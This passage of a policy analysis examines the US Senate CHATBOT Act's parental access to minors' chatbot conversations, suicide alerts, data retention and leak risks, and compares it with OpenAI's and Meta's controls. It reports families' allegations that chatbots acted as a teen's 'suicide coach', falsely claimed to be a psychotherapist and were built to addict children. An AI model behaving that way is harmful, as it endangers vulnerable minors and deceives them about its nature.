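They have some support for that argument. An account creates a continuing relationship, usually under terms the user must accept, and Ohio defended its own law partly as a rule about minors' contracts. In their April announcement from the Senate Commerce Committee, the sponsors accused some AI companies of using rewards, notifications and targeted advertising to keep adolescents engaged. A chatbot also answers the individual teenager typing, and can do so for months, which no book or game in *Brown* could do.

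An opponent would reply that the introduced bill already deals with rewards and notifications by locking a teen's settings, and bans targeted advertising to known minors. Neither protection needs a parent's consent. A judge might therefore ask what the consent rule adds, especially if the teenager could have the same conversation without signing in.

A lack of evidence could also be a problem. In *Brown*, the majority rejected California's studies because they showed at most a correlation between violent games and aggression. The CHATBOT Act would order a federal study of how chatbots affect minors, but Congress would impose the consent rule before it had the results.

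The Court in *Brown* also gave weight to the games industry's voluntary ratings, which already helped parents decide what their children could play. EFF similarly prefers to let parents who want family accounts choose a chatbot that offers them. OpenAI already lets parents link their accounts to a teenager's, so a challenger could argue that parents have a less restrictive option. Supporters could answer that voluntary controls protect only the children whose parents know about them, and that with a mandatory notice, other parents would at least learn that there was something to control.

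## Parents' access to a minor's conversations

Chatbot companies' current parental controls mostly keep a teenager's messages private from parents. But Section 5(a)(3) of the introduced bill, as published by the U.S. Senate, would require family accounts to let a parent open "a full record of the conversations and activity" of their child or teen with the chatbot. The record would presumably include the chatbot's replies. The bill does not define "activity", which might include uploaded photographs or the hours when the minor signed in.

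The company would also have to provide features for monitoring, analysing and understanding the record "at scale", another phrase the bill leaves undefined. A search box might be enough, or the company might have to build software that sorts conversations by topic and summarises them. Parents would probably need such features, since few would routinely read thousands of pages. After 16-year-old Adam Raine died, his father printed more than 3,000 pages of his son's conversations with ChatGPT, NBC News reported in 2025. But a parent who could search for signs of despair could also search for "pregnant" or the name of a daughter's girlfriend.

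Section 5(a)(4) requires alerts to parents when a minor tries to "bypass, disable, or violate" a control listed in section 5(a)(1), such as a time limit. The conversation record is in a different paragraph, so deleting a chat to hide it would probably not set off a required alert. Under the April text, a company would also not have to alert parents about anything a minor wrote, including messages about suicide.

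### Whose conversations a parent could read

Through a family account, parents could read the conversations of every child under 13 who used a covered chatbot, because children that young could not lawfully have any other kind of account. Parents of teens could do so only if they opened a family account. *Schatz, Cruz Introduce New Bill To Protect Kids On AI Chatbot Platforms*, from the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, describes the accounts as "optional for teen users". EFF is therefore wrong to call them "a default for teenagers", although a company would have to offer one whenever it asked a parent for consent.

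If a parent consented but declined the family account, the teen's settings would be locked and the parent could not read the teen's chats. But a mother who wanted to give her 17-year-old more time than the locked limit allowed would have to open a family account, which would also let her read his chats. She could choose not to, but he would have to trust that she hadn't read them.

A parent could also open the account after her son had already begun using the chatbot. The introduced bill sets no starting date for the "full record", so the company might have to show her his conversations from the year before, when he had good reason to think nobody at home could read them. How much she could see would depend on what the company had kept.

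#### Whether full access is on by default

Section 5(b)(1) requires each "parental control or setting described in subsection (a)" to start at its most protective level. The record is in subsection (a), and the drafters cited paragraph (1) alone when they meant only time limits and similar settings, which suggests that the default rule covers the record too. But the rule concerns protection "with respect to the use of" the chatbot, and reading a conversation afterwards doesn't restrict anyone's use of the chatbot. A company could also argue that some privacy from parents protects a 17-year-old.

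Section 5(a)(3) lets the parent open the record from the first day on either reading. The default rule matters more for the analysis tools, because if it applies to them, a company might have to scan and summarise a minor's conversations before the parent asks.

Treating the record as a setting would turn parental access on by default, but it may also let a parent turn that access off. If access were a standing power instead, it would have to remain available. A parent who wanted to promise a child privacy, and prove it, would therefore be better off if the record counted as a setting.

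#### Whether the minor would know

No clause of the introduced bill clearly requires a company to tell minors that a parent can read their chats. Section 5(c) requires the company to explain every control to the parent before the family account is set up. It also requires a "clear and conspicuous disclosure" with each default setting, but does not specify who must see it. Section 5(d) gives minors a way to contact the company and report violations of the controls, but this is little help to minors who don't know the controls exist.

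Companies could still tell minors that their parents can read their conversations, and many probably would. But the bill would also let parents read them secretly, the arrangement most likely to damage trust if a teenager found out.

The SAFE KIDS Act, from CHATBOT Act sponsors Curtis and Schiff, has a better rule. It would require a "clear and age-appropriate disclosure" when a parent links to a child's account, according to the text published by the U.S. Senate, telling the child that the parent may receive crisis alerts. One more sentence in the bill could extend the disclosure to the parent's access to the child's conversations.

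### The suicide alerts in the committee substitute

The substitute adopted in August requires companies to notify the parents of suicidal minors, which fills the most obvious gap in the April alerts. According to Cruz's prepared remarks, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, the duty applies only if the minor is connected to a family account.

The Office of Senator John Curtis describes the same duty without mentioning family accounts. In its summary, a company must notify a parent "as soon as feasibly possible" if a minor "asks about committing suicide". Under Cruz's description, a mother who consented to her son's account but declined a family account would not be warned, even though the company had her contact details from the consent process. A duty that depends on a minor asking about suicide could also miss a suicidal teenager who doesn't ask, or trigger a warning about one who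 asks for a school essay.

Curtis's office lists the duty to notify parents among provisions taken from the SAFE KIDS Act. Under that act, a company would not have to notify a parent if there was a reasonable basis, "as determined by the Commission", to believe that doing so was against the child's best interest. The office's summary does not mention this exception. Without it, if a girl wrote that she wanted to die because her stepfather was abusing her, the company might notify him.

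The exception would also be difficult to apply because "the Commission" is the FTC, a consumer protection agency that could not judge a family's situation within minutes. It would have to write general rules in advance, and companies would then need to recognise signs of abuse as well as signs of suicide.

### The supporters' case

At the bill's introduction, Schatz said that for some children chatbots were "replacing real life relationships, isolating kids from their families and friends". Curtis wanted parents, "not algorithms", to be in control, and Schiff called the bill a first step. After the August vote, in remarks published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz said the bill would help ensure that "parents can oversee their children's use of chatbots". Schatz referred more narrowly to parents managing AI use "by young kids".

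The Senate Commerce Committee's *Statements of Support for CHATBOT Act* collects 18 endorsements, none of which mentions reading a minor's conversations. Most praise parental tools, consent and safe defaults in general terms. Bull Moose Project says that parents have "almost no tools", and the Southern Baptists' public policy arm says that parents, not government or companies, are responsible for directing their children's upbringing. The Abundance Institute's statement is about the JAWBONE Act and does not mention the CHATBOT Act.

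Records of a minor's conversations help only if somebody reads them. In its endorsement of the Act, HSA Coalition hopes that family accounts will spare children the harms of social media, but adds that "even that safeguard still rests on the vigilance of parents and family".

#### What two families could not see

The strongest argument for access comes from parents whose children died. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died in 2024. She testified that he had explicitly told Character.AI's chatbots about his suicidal thoughts and that the platform had no way to alert an adult, Courthouse News reported. In Fox News' *Mother pushes for online safety after son dies by suicide*, she said one bot had falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist.

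Adam Raine's father, Matthew, appeared at the same Senate hearing, which Tech Policy Press covered in *US Senate Hearing on Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*. His family says Adam began using ChatGPT for homework and it became his confidant, then his "suicide coach". The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages. If so, the software had detected the danger while his parents knew nothing of it.

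These accounts come from the families, and courts have not ruled on much of what they allege. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle suits brought by several families, according to Legis1. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes another case, that of Juliana, a Colorado girl who started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

Supporters can argue that a parent with a family account might have seen the change months before the crisis. An alert about suicide comes late and depends on the company's software detecting the right message. A full record would also show a boy talking to a chatbot every night until two in the morning, or telling it things he used to tell his friends. No single message like that would trigger an alert, but a mother who knew him might recognise what was happening.

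That is an advantage, but only if the parent has opened the account and looked. An alert would address the cases more directly. Garcia complained that nobody notified an adult, and the bill as introduced would not have required a company to do so.

Bereaved parents have also put much of the blame on the products. In Fox News' *Mother says AI chatbot encouraged 14-year-old son to commit suicide*, Maria Raine, Adam's mother, said OpenAI had twice weakened its safety guardrails before he died. In a letter to Congress quoted in Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026), parents accused technology companies of deliberately designing products to addict and manipulate children. Access to transcripts would let parents see such a design at work but would not change it.

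#### What surveys add

According to the findings in Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, about two-thirds of teenagers used chatbots in 2025, and a third had chosen an AI "companion" over a person for a serious conversation.

Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), based on an autumn 2025 survey of American teenagers and their parents, found that 12 per cent of teenagers said they had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, a lower figure for a narrower question. It also found that 64 per cent of teenagers used chatbots, while only about half of parents said their teenager did.

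Some parents therefore don't know the account exists. Under the bill's consent rule, they would learn about new accounts without anyone getting access to conversations. The surveys are good evidence for requiring that notice. They are weaker evidence for giving parents the full record of conversations, because most teenagers in Pew's survey were not using chatbots for emotional support, and a family account would give parents access to their chats too.

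### One record for ages 8 and 17

Mullin, writing for EFF, objects that parents supervise an 8-year-old and a 17-year-old differently but would get the same monitoring system for both. CCIA's *Senate Commerce Committee to Markup Several Bills Aimed at Online Safety* (2026) criticizes "prescriptive federal mandates" that would replace parents' discretion. The Reason Foundation adds that Congress would fix product design as it stood on the day the bill became law.

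The criticism is only partly right about the controls as a whole, since a parent could set a different time limit for each child. It is right about the record of conversations, because Section 5(b)(2) requires companies to offer several preset tiers for chatbot memory, but the bill requires none for how much parents can read. The company has to make the whole record available to parents, whether the user is 8 or 17. It could also build a summary view, and a tactful parent could read only that, but the full text would still be available.

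ITIF, which favours parental controls, wants tools that parents can tailor, because a feature that harms one child may be valuable for another. Privacy may likewise help an anxious 16-year-old who rehearses difficult conversations with a chatbot, while another 16-year-old may be using it to hide an eating disorder.

#### Health, sexuality and abuse

Teenagers ask chatbots about things they don't want to ask a parent, such as a missed period or whether they might be gay. If their parents could read the answers, some would stop asking. Others might be punished or lose their home over a question.

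Research on medical confidentiality gives an idea of the size of this effect. Diane Reddy, Raymond Fleming and Carolyne Swain surveyed 950 girls under 18 at Planned Parenthood clinics in Wisconsin for *Effect of Mandatory Parental Notification on Adolescent Girls' Use of Sexual Health Care Services* (2002). Fifty-nine per cent said that if the clinics had to tell their parents they were seeking prescribed contraceptives, they would stop using all the clinics' sexual health services, delay testing or treatment for infections, or give up particular services. The girls were predicting their own behaviour, and teenagers who already use a clinic are not typical. Losing access to a chatbot would also be no worse than losing access to a nurse, except for someone who has no nurse to ask.

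Supporters could reply that a clinic is a poor comparison because a chatbot lacks a nurse's training, licence and professional duty to the patient. If a chatbot gives a 14-year-old dangerous advice about pills, the parent may be the only person able to notice.

The objection is hardest to answer when the parent is abusive. Federal medical privacy rules allow a clinic to refuse a parent access to a child's records if it reasonably believes that the parent is abusing the child and that access would not be in the child's interest. The bill as introduced has no such exception. If a father held the family account and his son asked a chatbot how to report him for abuse, the company would have to let the father read the question.

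A teenager's friends also lose some privacy. If a teenager asks a chatbot how to help a classmate who has an abusive boyfriend, the classmate's secret goes into a record that the teenager's parents can search.

#### Moving somewhere else

A teenager who knows or suspects that a parent is reading their conversations can avoid this in several ways that the bill, as introduced, leaves open. They can use a chatbot that works without signing in, give a false birth date, or use a friend's account. Teenagers with some technical skill can also run a freely available model on their own computer, where no company keeps a record.

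The teenagers who leave are likely to be those with the most to hide, and some of them will be in trouble. Their parents might see only homework questions and conclude that all was well. The substitute's crisis alerts would not help these teenagers either, because an alert requires the conversation to be linked to a parent's account. No one knows how many would leave, because no large chatbot has operated under such a rule.

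### What research on monitoring has found

Psychologists have studied how parents learn about teenagers' lives for decades, though mostly not in relation to chatbots. *A Reinterpretation of Parental Monitoring in Longitudinal Perspective* (2010), by Margaret Kerr, Håkan Stattin and William Burk, followed 938 Swedish seventh and eighth graders and their parents over two years. It compared what teenagers volunteered with what parents tried to find out by asking questions or setting rules. Teenagers' willingness to talk predicted how much parents later knew, but the parents' own efforts predicted neither that knowledge nor changes in delinquency.

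Skyler Hawk, Loes Keijsers and colleagues looked more directly at intrusion in *I Still Haven't Found What I'm Looking For* (2013). They followed 497 Dutch adolescents, about 13 years old at the start, and both their parents for three years. When teenagers felt their parents were invading their privacy, the parents reported knowing less about them a year later. For mothers, the teenagers' increased secrecy helped explain this.

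Studies of monitoring software suggest the same, though on weaker evidence. For *Safety vs. Surveillance* (2018), Arup Kumar Ghosh, Karla Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues analysed 736 reviews that children and teenagers wrote about 37 parental-control apps. Of these, 76 per cent gave the app one star. Many reviewers said the apps were invasive and had harmed their relationship with their parents. People who are angry about an app are more likely to review it, so the figure does not show how most monitored teenagers feel.

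The findings about trust probably apply to chatbots, since the relationship between parent and teenager is the same. The findings about knowledge apply less well. A Swedish mother in the study who wanted to know where her son had been had to rely largely on what he or other people told her, whereas a mother with a full chat record would not need him to tell her anything, at least until he switched to another service. None of the three studies tested whether reading private messages prevents suicide, and they provide little evidence about 8-year-olds, whose parents supervise them closely anyway.

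They suggest that a parent who reads everything risks losing information the teenager would have volunteered. That risk may be worth taking when a child is in danger, but it is harder to justify when the parent has no particular cause for concern.

### What parents can see now

OpenAI and Meta both give parents some information while keeping the messages themselves from them.

A parent and a teen can link their ChatGPT accounts by invitation, and either can end the link. The parent can set quiet hours and turn off features such as voice or image generation, but cannot read or monitor conversations, according to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*. If OpenAI's systems detect a possible serious self-harm concern, a small team of trained reviewers assesses it, and the company may then notify the parent, sharing only the information needed to support the teen's safety.

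In July 2026 OpenAI extended these notifications to cover teens whose accounts it bans for violent activity. An update to its *Introducing parental controls* (2025) says the notices are not meant for fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger. The exclusions show how easily software can mistake ordinary teenage writing for a threat. The bill's tools for analysing conversations "at scale" would have the same problem.

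The weakness of the ChatGPT system is that a teen has to agree to it. If the teen unlinks the accounts, OpenAI tells the parent, but the controls and alerts end.

Meta shows parents who supervise a teen's account up to ten topics the teen has raised with Meta AI in the past seven days. Teens see the same list, and parents do not see the messages or replies, according to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*. A question about helping a friend whose siblings ignore him would appear as "Relationships".

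Meta's topic labels are so broad that they can mislead parents. When a teen raises any subtopic, Meta displays the main topic with all its possible subtopics. If a boy asks about a sprained ankle, his parents may see "Health and Well-being" with substance use and recovery listed underneath. Meta explains this on its help page, but a worried parent may not have read it.

Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) said in April that the company was developing alerts for attempts to discuss suicide or self-harm. It also said the number of American teens under supervision had more than doubled in a year, but didn't give the number. Supporters of the bill can fairly point out that voluntary tools don't help families who never turn them on.

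In March 2025, Character.AI introduced a weekly email that told parents their teen's average daily time on the service, the characters the teen talked to most and the time spent with each, but did not include the conversations. Later that year, the company ended open-ended chats for under-18s, so parents now have less to monitor. Google began opening Gemini in 2025 to under-13s with accounts supervised through Family Link, its parental-control service, although EFF has stated that Gemini excludes children under 13. Google told parents that they could turn Gemini off and would be notified when their child first used it.

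The table compares the two most detailed current systems with the two Senate bills.

| System | Can a parent read messages? | What else can a parent see? | Crisis alerts | What the minor knows or controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | No | Which settings are on | Yes, after human review | Teen accepts the link and can end it |
| Meta AI | No | Up to ten topics from the past week | In development in April 2026 | Teen sees the same topics |
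| SAFE KIDS Act | Not required | Each chatbot's name and the length of each interaction | Yes, with a best-interest exception | Company must disclose that alerts are possible |
| CHATBOT Act as introduced | Yes, in full | Tools for analysing the record | None about self-harm | No clear duty to tell the minor |

If the CHATBOT Act became law as introduced, OpenAI and Meta would have to build a way for parents with family accounts to read their children's messages on any service the bill covered. OpenAI would also have to stop assuring teens that linking accounts does not let a parent see their conversations.

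### Less than a full transcript

Congress could require companies to alert parents to a crisis without sharing a transcript. The CHAT Act 2.0, a separate bill, combines parental controls with a notification when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts, according to Senator Andy Kim's office. An alert without a transcript would answer Garcia's complaint most directly and keep a minor's questions about sex or faith private.

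However, alerts will often be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million teens are connected to their parents and 1,000 of them are in serious danger in a given month. Software that detects 90 per cent of those teens and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the others would produce 900 correct alerts and 4,995 false ones, so about 85 per cent of the alerts would be false.

Human review, which OpenAI uses, can remove many of the false alerts, but it takes time and lets strangers read some of the most private things a teenager has written. Most parents would probably accept that, along with a fair number of false alarms, when the concern is a possible suicide. They might feel differently about alerts for drugs or sex, so it matters that alerts are limited to a narrow set of risks.

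Topic summaries can help start a conversation, which is how Meta presents them, and the research on disclosure suggests that such a conversation is worth having. In the OpenAI announcement, Robbie Torney of the advocacy group Common Sense Media similarly says that parental controls work best alongside "ongoing conversations about responsible AI use" and clear family rules. But the Raines would not have learned much from summaries as broad as Meta's, because a topic like "Health and Well-being" could refer to a running injury.

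Access could also narrow as a child grows. Parents might read every conversation until the child turns 13, see topics and crisis alerts until 16, and receive only the alerts after that. This would answer EFF's complaint about 8-year-olds and 17-year-olds without leaving the younger ones unsupervised. The company would need to know each minor's age more precisely, though the parent could supply a birth date when giving consent. A fixed schedule would still suit some families badly, because a troubled 17-year-old may need more supervision than a steady 14-year-old.

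A bill could let the parent of an older teen ask for fuller access, provided the company told the teen first and could refuse where it had good reason to suspect abuse. The warning would give a determined teen time to delete conversations or leave, but it would also give a frightened teen time to tell someone else.

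## What would be stored, what deleted, and who else could obtain it

Before a parent can read a minor's conversations, a company has to store them, and people other than the parent may then be able to get hold of them. The introduced bill, as the U.S. Senate published it, has no general rule on storage. It treats four kinds of data differently:

| Data | When the company must delete it | Main gap |
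|---|---|---|
| Proof of age or parenthood | When it no longer needs the data to comply or to show that it complied | Covers only data the company collects "voluntarily" |
| Conversation record | No date given | No limit on storage or on training AI models |
| Chatbot memory | When the parent's chosen limit runs out | Covers only the memory used to write replies |
| Data from closed accounts | Immediately, subject to a 90-day right to a copy | Covers only accounts closed because of the new law's start |

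### Proof of age and parenthood

Section 7(c) is the bill's strictest privacy rule. It lets companies use voluntarily collected data only for compliance, which would stop a company from, for example, training face-recognition software on selfies from an age check.

The rule sets no fixed retention period. The federal government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to keep its evidence of consent for that long. But section 7(c) allows only what is "minimally necessary" to demonstrate compliance. A database entry recording that a mother passed a card check on 3 March, without her card details, would probably be enough.

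Senators could strengthen the rule by deleting the word "voluntarily", which may leave data collected for parental consent outside these limits.

### The conversation record

Section 5(a)(3) entitles a parent with a family account to a "full record" but sets no retention period. It is also unclear whether that record must include chats a minor has deleted. A company could argue that a full record means only what it still holds. A regulator could answer that minors should not be able to block a parent's access by deleting chats. A cautious company might therefore hide deleted chats from the minor while keeping them for the parent, and stop offering minors temporary chats that never enter their history.

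Section 7(c) probably would not limit this record of minors' conversations. A company collects conversations mainly to run its chatbot, and if it keeps them longer so that a parent can read them, it does so because the law requires it rather than voluntarily. The introduced bill also lets companies train AI models on minors' conversations, since its only specific limit on commercial use of those conversations is the ban on targeted advertising.

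The crisis duties in the committee substitute could create another sensitive file. A company would presumably keep a list of the minors it had flagged as suicidal, to show that it had referred them to help.

### A confession the chatbot forgets

A parent can set the memory limit in section 5(a)(2) by time or by number of inputs. The limit applies only to the memory the chatbot uses to generate replies.

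Suppose Leo, 14, has a family account, and his mother leaves the memory limit at one hour, the shortest period offered. On Monday evening he tells the chatbot that he stole a pair of headphones and is afraid the shop filmed him. When he asks on Tuesday whether he should take them back, the theft is no longer in the chatbot's memory, so it has to ask what he means.

The log still contains Monday's message and the chatbot's reply. Leo's mother, or anyone who has her password, can find them by searching for "stole". The introduced bill has no clause that would require the company to delete them, even after Leo turns 18.

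The memory limit protects Leo from the chatbot itself, which cannot raise the theft weeks later or use his old fears to keep him talking. But a parent who sees a setting called "delete after one hour" could easily believe the conversation no longer exists. Section 5(c) requires a disclosure that "defines the scope of the setting" in terms an ordinary consumer can understand, so a company should have to explain the difference between clearing the chatbot's memory and deleting the conversation.

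A short memory can also be dangerous. If Leo had written on Monday that he wanted to die, the chatbot would start Tuesday's conversation without that information.

A model trained on a user's message might retain traces of it that no memory setting could remove. The bill as introduced does not define "memory," and a company would probably argue that the word does not cover a trained model.

### Accounts that close

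When companies closed minors' accounts as the law took effect, section 3(c) would require them to delete the minors' personal data immediately but also to provide a copy on request for 90 days. CCIA calls these obligations contradictory and says that fulfilling both "may prove impossible".

The introduced text is less contradictory than CCIA's criticism suggests. The deletion duty is "subject to" the paragraph on copies, so the right to a copy comes first. A company would probably have to keep everything for 90 days, because it could not know who would ask for a copy. A company that preferred to delete immediately might argue that it owes a copy only where "technically feasible", and that it cannot copy what it has erased. CCIA was commenting on an August draft, which may have worded the clause differently.

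The right to a copy belongs to the user "or parent of such user". A father who refused to consent to his 16-year-old daughter's account could therefore ask for what she typed into it before the law took effect. This is the only case in which the introduced bill would give a parent a teenager's messages without a family account. The clause does not specify how the company should check that he is her father.

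CCIA's security warning is more persuasive here. It argues that companies would have to build new public-facing ways to send out sensitive data, which attackers could exploit. Companies would also be closing many accounts at once, so an impostor's request might arrive among thousands of legitimate ones.

Accounts that close later get less protection. If Leo's mother had consented only to an ordinary teen account and then revoked her consent, section 4(b) would let the company suspend the account without deleting any data. The introduced bill also does not provide for a teen's eighteenth birthday. The company might have five years of conversations and no instruction to end the parent's access, give the record to the new adult or erase it.

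### How permanent the record would be

EFF told the committee that the bill would require a "permanent, centralized record" of teenagers' conversations. The introduced bill does not require companies to keep conversations forever, but it also does not require them to delete any while an account remains open. A company could therefore choose to make a teenager's record permanent in practice.

The COPPA rule, as the FTC amended it in 2025, would still apply to children under 13. It forbids companies to keep a child's personal information indefinitely, so "permanent" is wrong for this age group. Companies may keep the information only as long as they reasonably need it for the purpose they collected it for, and must publish a retention policy with a timeframe for deletion. They must also have a written security programme and assess the risks at least once a year. A parent can direct a company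 to delete a child's information.

Once a parent had set up a family account for a 10-year-old, the company would have the actual knowledge that triggers those duties. The rule could still allow long retention, because a company could claim that it needs to keep the conversations for parental review until the account is closed.

The bill uses COPPA's consent process for teenagers but omits its retention and security rules for them, which would address much of EFF's objection. Congress could extend those rules to teenagers' records in a sentence or two.

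EFF also claims that the bill requires the records to exist but "addresses none of those risks", meaning access by hackers, identity thieves, civil litigants and others. The claim is nearly right for conversations, which EFF was writing about, though Section 7(c) does address some of the risk to proof of age. The memory limit does not shrink the log, and the introduced bill sets no security standard for it. Companies would still have to obey other laws. The FTC already treats careless data security as an unfair practice, and state laws require companies to tell people about many kinds of breach.

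### Who else could read it

#### Hackers and leaks

An AI toy provides the closest precedent for a leak from a family account. In January 2026 Wired reported that security researchers Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis had entered a web portal run by Bondu, which makes a talking stuffed animal, just by logging in with a Google account. Bondu had built the portal partly to let parents check on their children's conversations. It exposed more than 50,000 transcripts, along with children's names and birth dates. Bondu quickly took the portal down and said it had found no evidence that anyone else had got in. The researchers could not see conversations that parents or staff had deleted.

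Ordinary chatbots have leaked user data too. Early in 2026, 404 Media reported that Chat & Ask AI, an app that gives users access to other companies' models, had exposed about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. Some users had asked how to kill themselves. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found chat histories in an unprotected database belonging to the Chinese company DeepSeek. All of these leaks came from basic setup mistakes, which more legal paperwork might not have prevented.

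Children's chats can be especially revealing. A Common Sense Media survey found that 37 per cent of 9- to 17-year-olds who use AI have discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, and other organisations cited this figure in a letter to the committee on 4 August (EPIC, 2026).

#### Someone with the parent's password

A thief may be able to get a child's conversations without attacking the company. EFF raised the risks of account compromise and family disputes in its July post on the bill. If Leo's parents had separated, his father might still know an old password of his mother's and could use it to read Leo's conversations without her knowledge. If she managed three children's accounts through one login, he might be able to read all three records.

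The bill as introduced does not require a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, or an alert when someone opens the record from a new device. Both are cheap and common. Companies might add them anyway, but the bill could require them along with the record.

#### The other parent and other litigants

In a custody case, Leo's father could also ask for the record openly. Courts can order people to produce documents under their control, and many courts include documents they have a legal right to obtain. The bill would give Leo's mother that right, so his father's lawyer could ask her for the record and search it for complaints about her or her new partner. Without a family account, the lawyer would have to ask Leo or the company, which would usually be harder. A judge could refuse the request or limit it to protect Leo, but the introduced bill has no rule against this use of the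 record.

Opponents in a lawsuit might also seek a child's chatbot conversations. If a girl sued her school over bullying and claimed emotional distress, the school's lawyers might ask for what she had told a chatbot about it. The federal Stored Communications Act generally stops email providers from giving the contents of messages to private litigants, but whether it covers chatbot conversations is less settled. Even if it does, it would not stop a court from ordering the girl or her parents to produce them.

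Users' chats can also end up in a lawsuit that has nothing to do with them. In May 2025, in the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered free and paid consumer accounts and included chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erases within 30 days. The company had to keep saving them until 26 September 2025.

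Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld that order in January 2026. The publishers were looking for copies of their articles, not users' secrets, and a protective order restricted who could see the data. Still, the case shows that a court can suspend a company's deletion schedule, although the publishers could not obtain data that OpenAI had already erased.

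#### Police

Police generally need a warrant to make a company hand over the contents of private messages, and OpenAI's policy is to require one. In October 2025, Forbes reported what it described as the first known federal warrant for OpenAI's information about the person behind particular ChatGPT prompts. The investigation concerned a child-abuse website. Companies can also report conversations to police voluntarily. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might do so when its reviewers judged that a conversation involved an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others.

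A detective with a warrant could seek Leo's confession from the company whether or not the bill passed. If it did pass, his mother could also give officers a copy without a warrant, perhaps believing that it would help him.

Leo could not count on the confidentiality he would have with a lawyer, either. In February 2026, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect a fraud defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's Claude. If Leo asked a chatbot what to tell the police, prosecutors might be able to use the question against him.

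### What the bill would add to existing risks

Much of this danger already exists because chatbot companies keep logs for their own reasons. ChatGPT stores ordinary conversations until the user deletes them, and Google's Gemini keeps them for 18 months by default. Thieves, litigants and police could still try to obtain those logs if the Senate rejected the bill.

If companies decided that a full record had to include deleted chats, the bill would add some risk for teenagers who now delete theirs. It would also give another person a login to the record and require tools for analysing it. AI has made it much easier for a thief to search stolen raw transcripts for secrets, but a company's summary of a boy's thefts and worries would make that search unnecessary.

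The change would be greatest at services that store little. A small company might offer a chatbot that deletes every conversation when the user closes the window. If the company also offered accounts and met the bill's other definitions, it would have to start keeping a log for any minor with a family account. EFF's objection is strongest here, because the bill would require a record that did not exist before. For ChatGPT, the bill would mostly give someone else access to a record that OpenAI already holds.

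Under the bill, closing the accounts of known minors without consent would also erase years of old conversations, provided the company deleted them after the 90 days.

### Designs that keep less

#### Fixed deletion dates

Deleting messages after a set period is the simplest protection. A teenager who sent 20 messages a day from her thirteenth birthday to her eighteenth would leave a log of about 36,500 messages. If the company deleted each one after 90 days, a thief would find at most 1,800, or about 5 per cent. Her parents would still have three months to notice that something was wrong.

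Early deletion can destroy evidence that a family needs. About seven months of conversations showed Adam Raine's father what his son had been telling ChatGPT, and the family's lawsuit relies on them. Under a 30-day limit, most of them would have been deleted. A law could let a family freeze the record after a death or serious injury, but the family would have to act before the deletion date.

#### Encryption that only the family can open

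A company could also store the record in a form that it cannot read. When a parent set up the account, the parent's phone would create two linked keys, one to encrypt data and one to decrypt it, and send the company only the first. The company's computers would still have to read each message to answer it, and could check it for signs of suicidal intent at that point. They would then encrypt a copy for storage and delete the readable one.

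Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, launched a chatbot called Lumo in 2025 that stores users' chat histories in a similar way. The SAFE KIDS Act, in the text published by the U.S. Senate, defines "encrypted user content", which covers content that a provider cannot read without circumventing its own security. The CHATBOT Act as introduced has no such definition, but it does not forbid this design.

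If the record were encrypted with a key that only the parent held, a hacker who copied the company's database would get only scrambled text, and so would a detective who served the company with a warrant for old conversations. Tools for analysing the record would have to run on the parent's phone, and a parent who lost the key could lose the record. Encryption would not help much in a custody case, because a judge could order the parent to open the record.

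#### The Youth AI Privacy Act

Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would set its own limits on chatbot memory. In the substitute text published by the U.S. Senate, before the committee amended it, a chatbot could use a known minor's personal data only within the current "session". A session would end 12 hours after the minor's last message or three days after the session began, whichever came first. The chatbot could not extend the session by sending a message.

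A parent could choose longer limits by giving verifiable consent, but no session could last more than 30 days in total. The company could not make that consent a condition of using the chatbot. Leo's chatbot could remember the headphones on Tuesday morning, but normally not by the following week.

The substitute would also ban companies from profiling known minors or training models on their data, except to find and fix risks of harm. EFF objects that this exception is vague and could lead companies to collect more from young people. It likes some of the bill's limits on chat logs but wants them to protect everyone. EPIC and its allies defend the exception as necessary for safety. They argue that without a limit on memory, a chatbot could draw repeatedly on a child's "fears, insecurities, and private disclosures" to deepen an artificial relationship.

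The session limits restrict what the chatbot may use but do not require the company to erase its log. Another clause would bar a company from processing what a known minor types except to write replies or deal with risks of harm, and the bill defines processing to include analysing, organising or "otherwise handling" data. Keeping the messages so that a parent can read and search them does not fit easily within either purpose.

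The two bills seem to conflict, since the CHATBOT Act would require companies to do that. If both became law, a court might treat the family account as an exception, but it would be better for Congress to write that exception into law.

Reports differ on whether the 30-day cap survived. *US Senate committee approves KOSA, children's AI safety bills*, from IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists, reported that the committee voted 15 to 13 for a Cruz amendment to remove the cap and a clause on automatic deletion. Broadband Breakfast reported that the cap survived. The Senate Commerce Committee lists "Cruz 1, as modified" among the amendments it adopted, which supports IAPP's account but does not give the final wording.

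Cruz objected to a single cap for every family, while Markey called the cap "a reasonable guardrail against effectively having a permanent memory for minors". Their dispute concerned only what the chatbot remembers. Cruz's bill lets parents choose the cap, but it also requires the separate log, which raises the same worry about permanence.

The committee also weakened Markey's bill. It removed individuals' right to sue companies that break the rules, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026).

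#### The People-First Chatbot Act

A House bill would protect adults' conversations as well. Democrats Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Greg Casar of Texas introduced the People-First Chatbot Act (H.R. 9619) on 9 July 2026. It is based on a model bill that EPIC (2026) wrote with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group.

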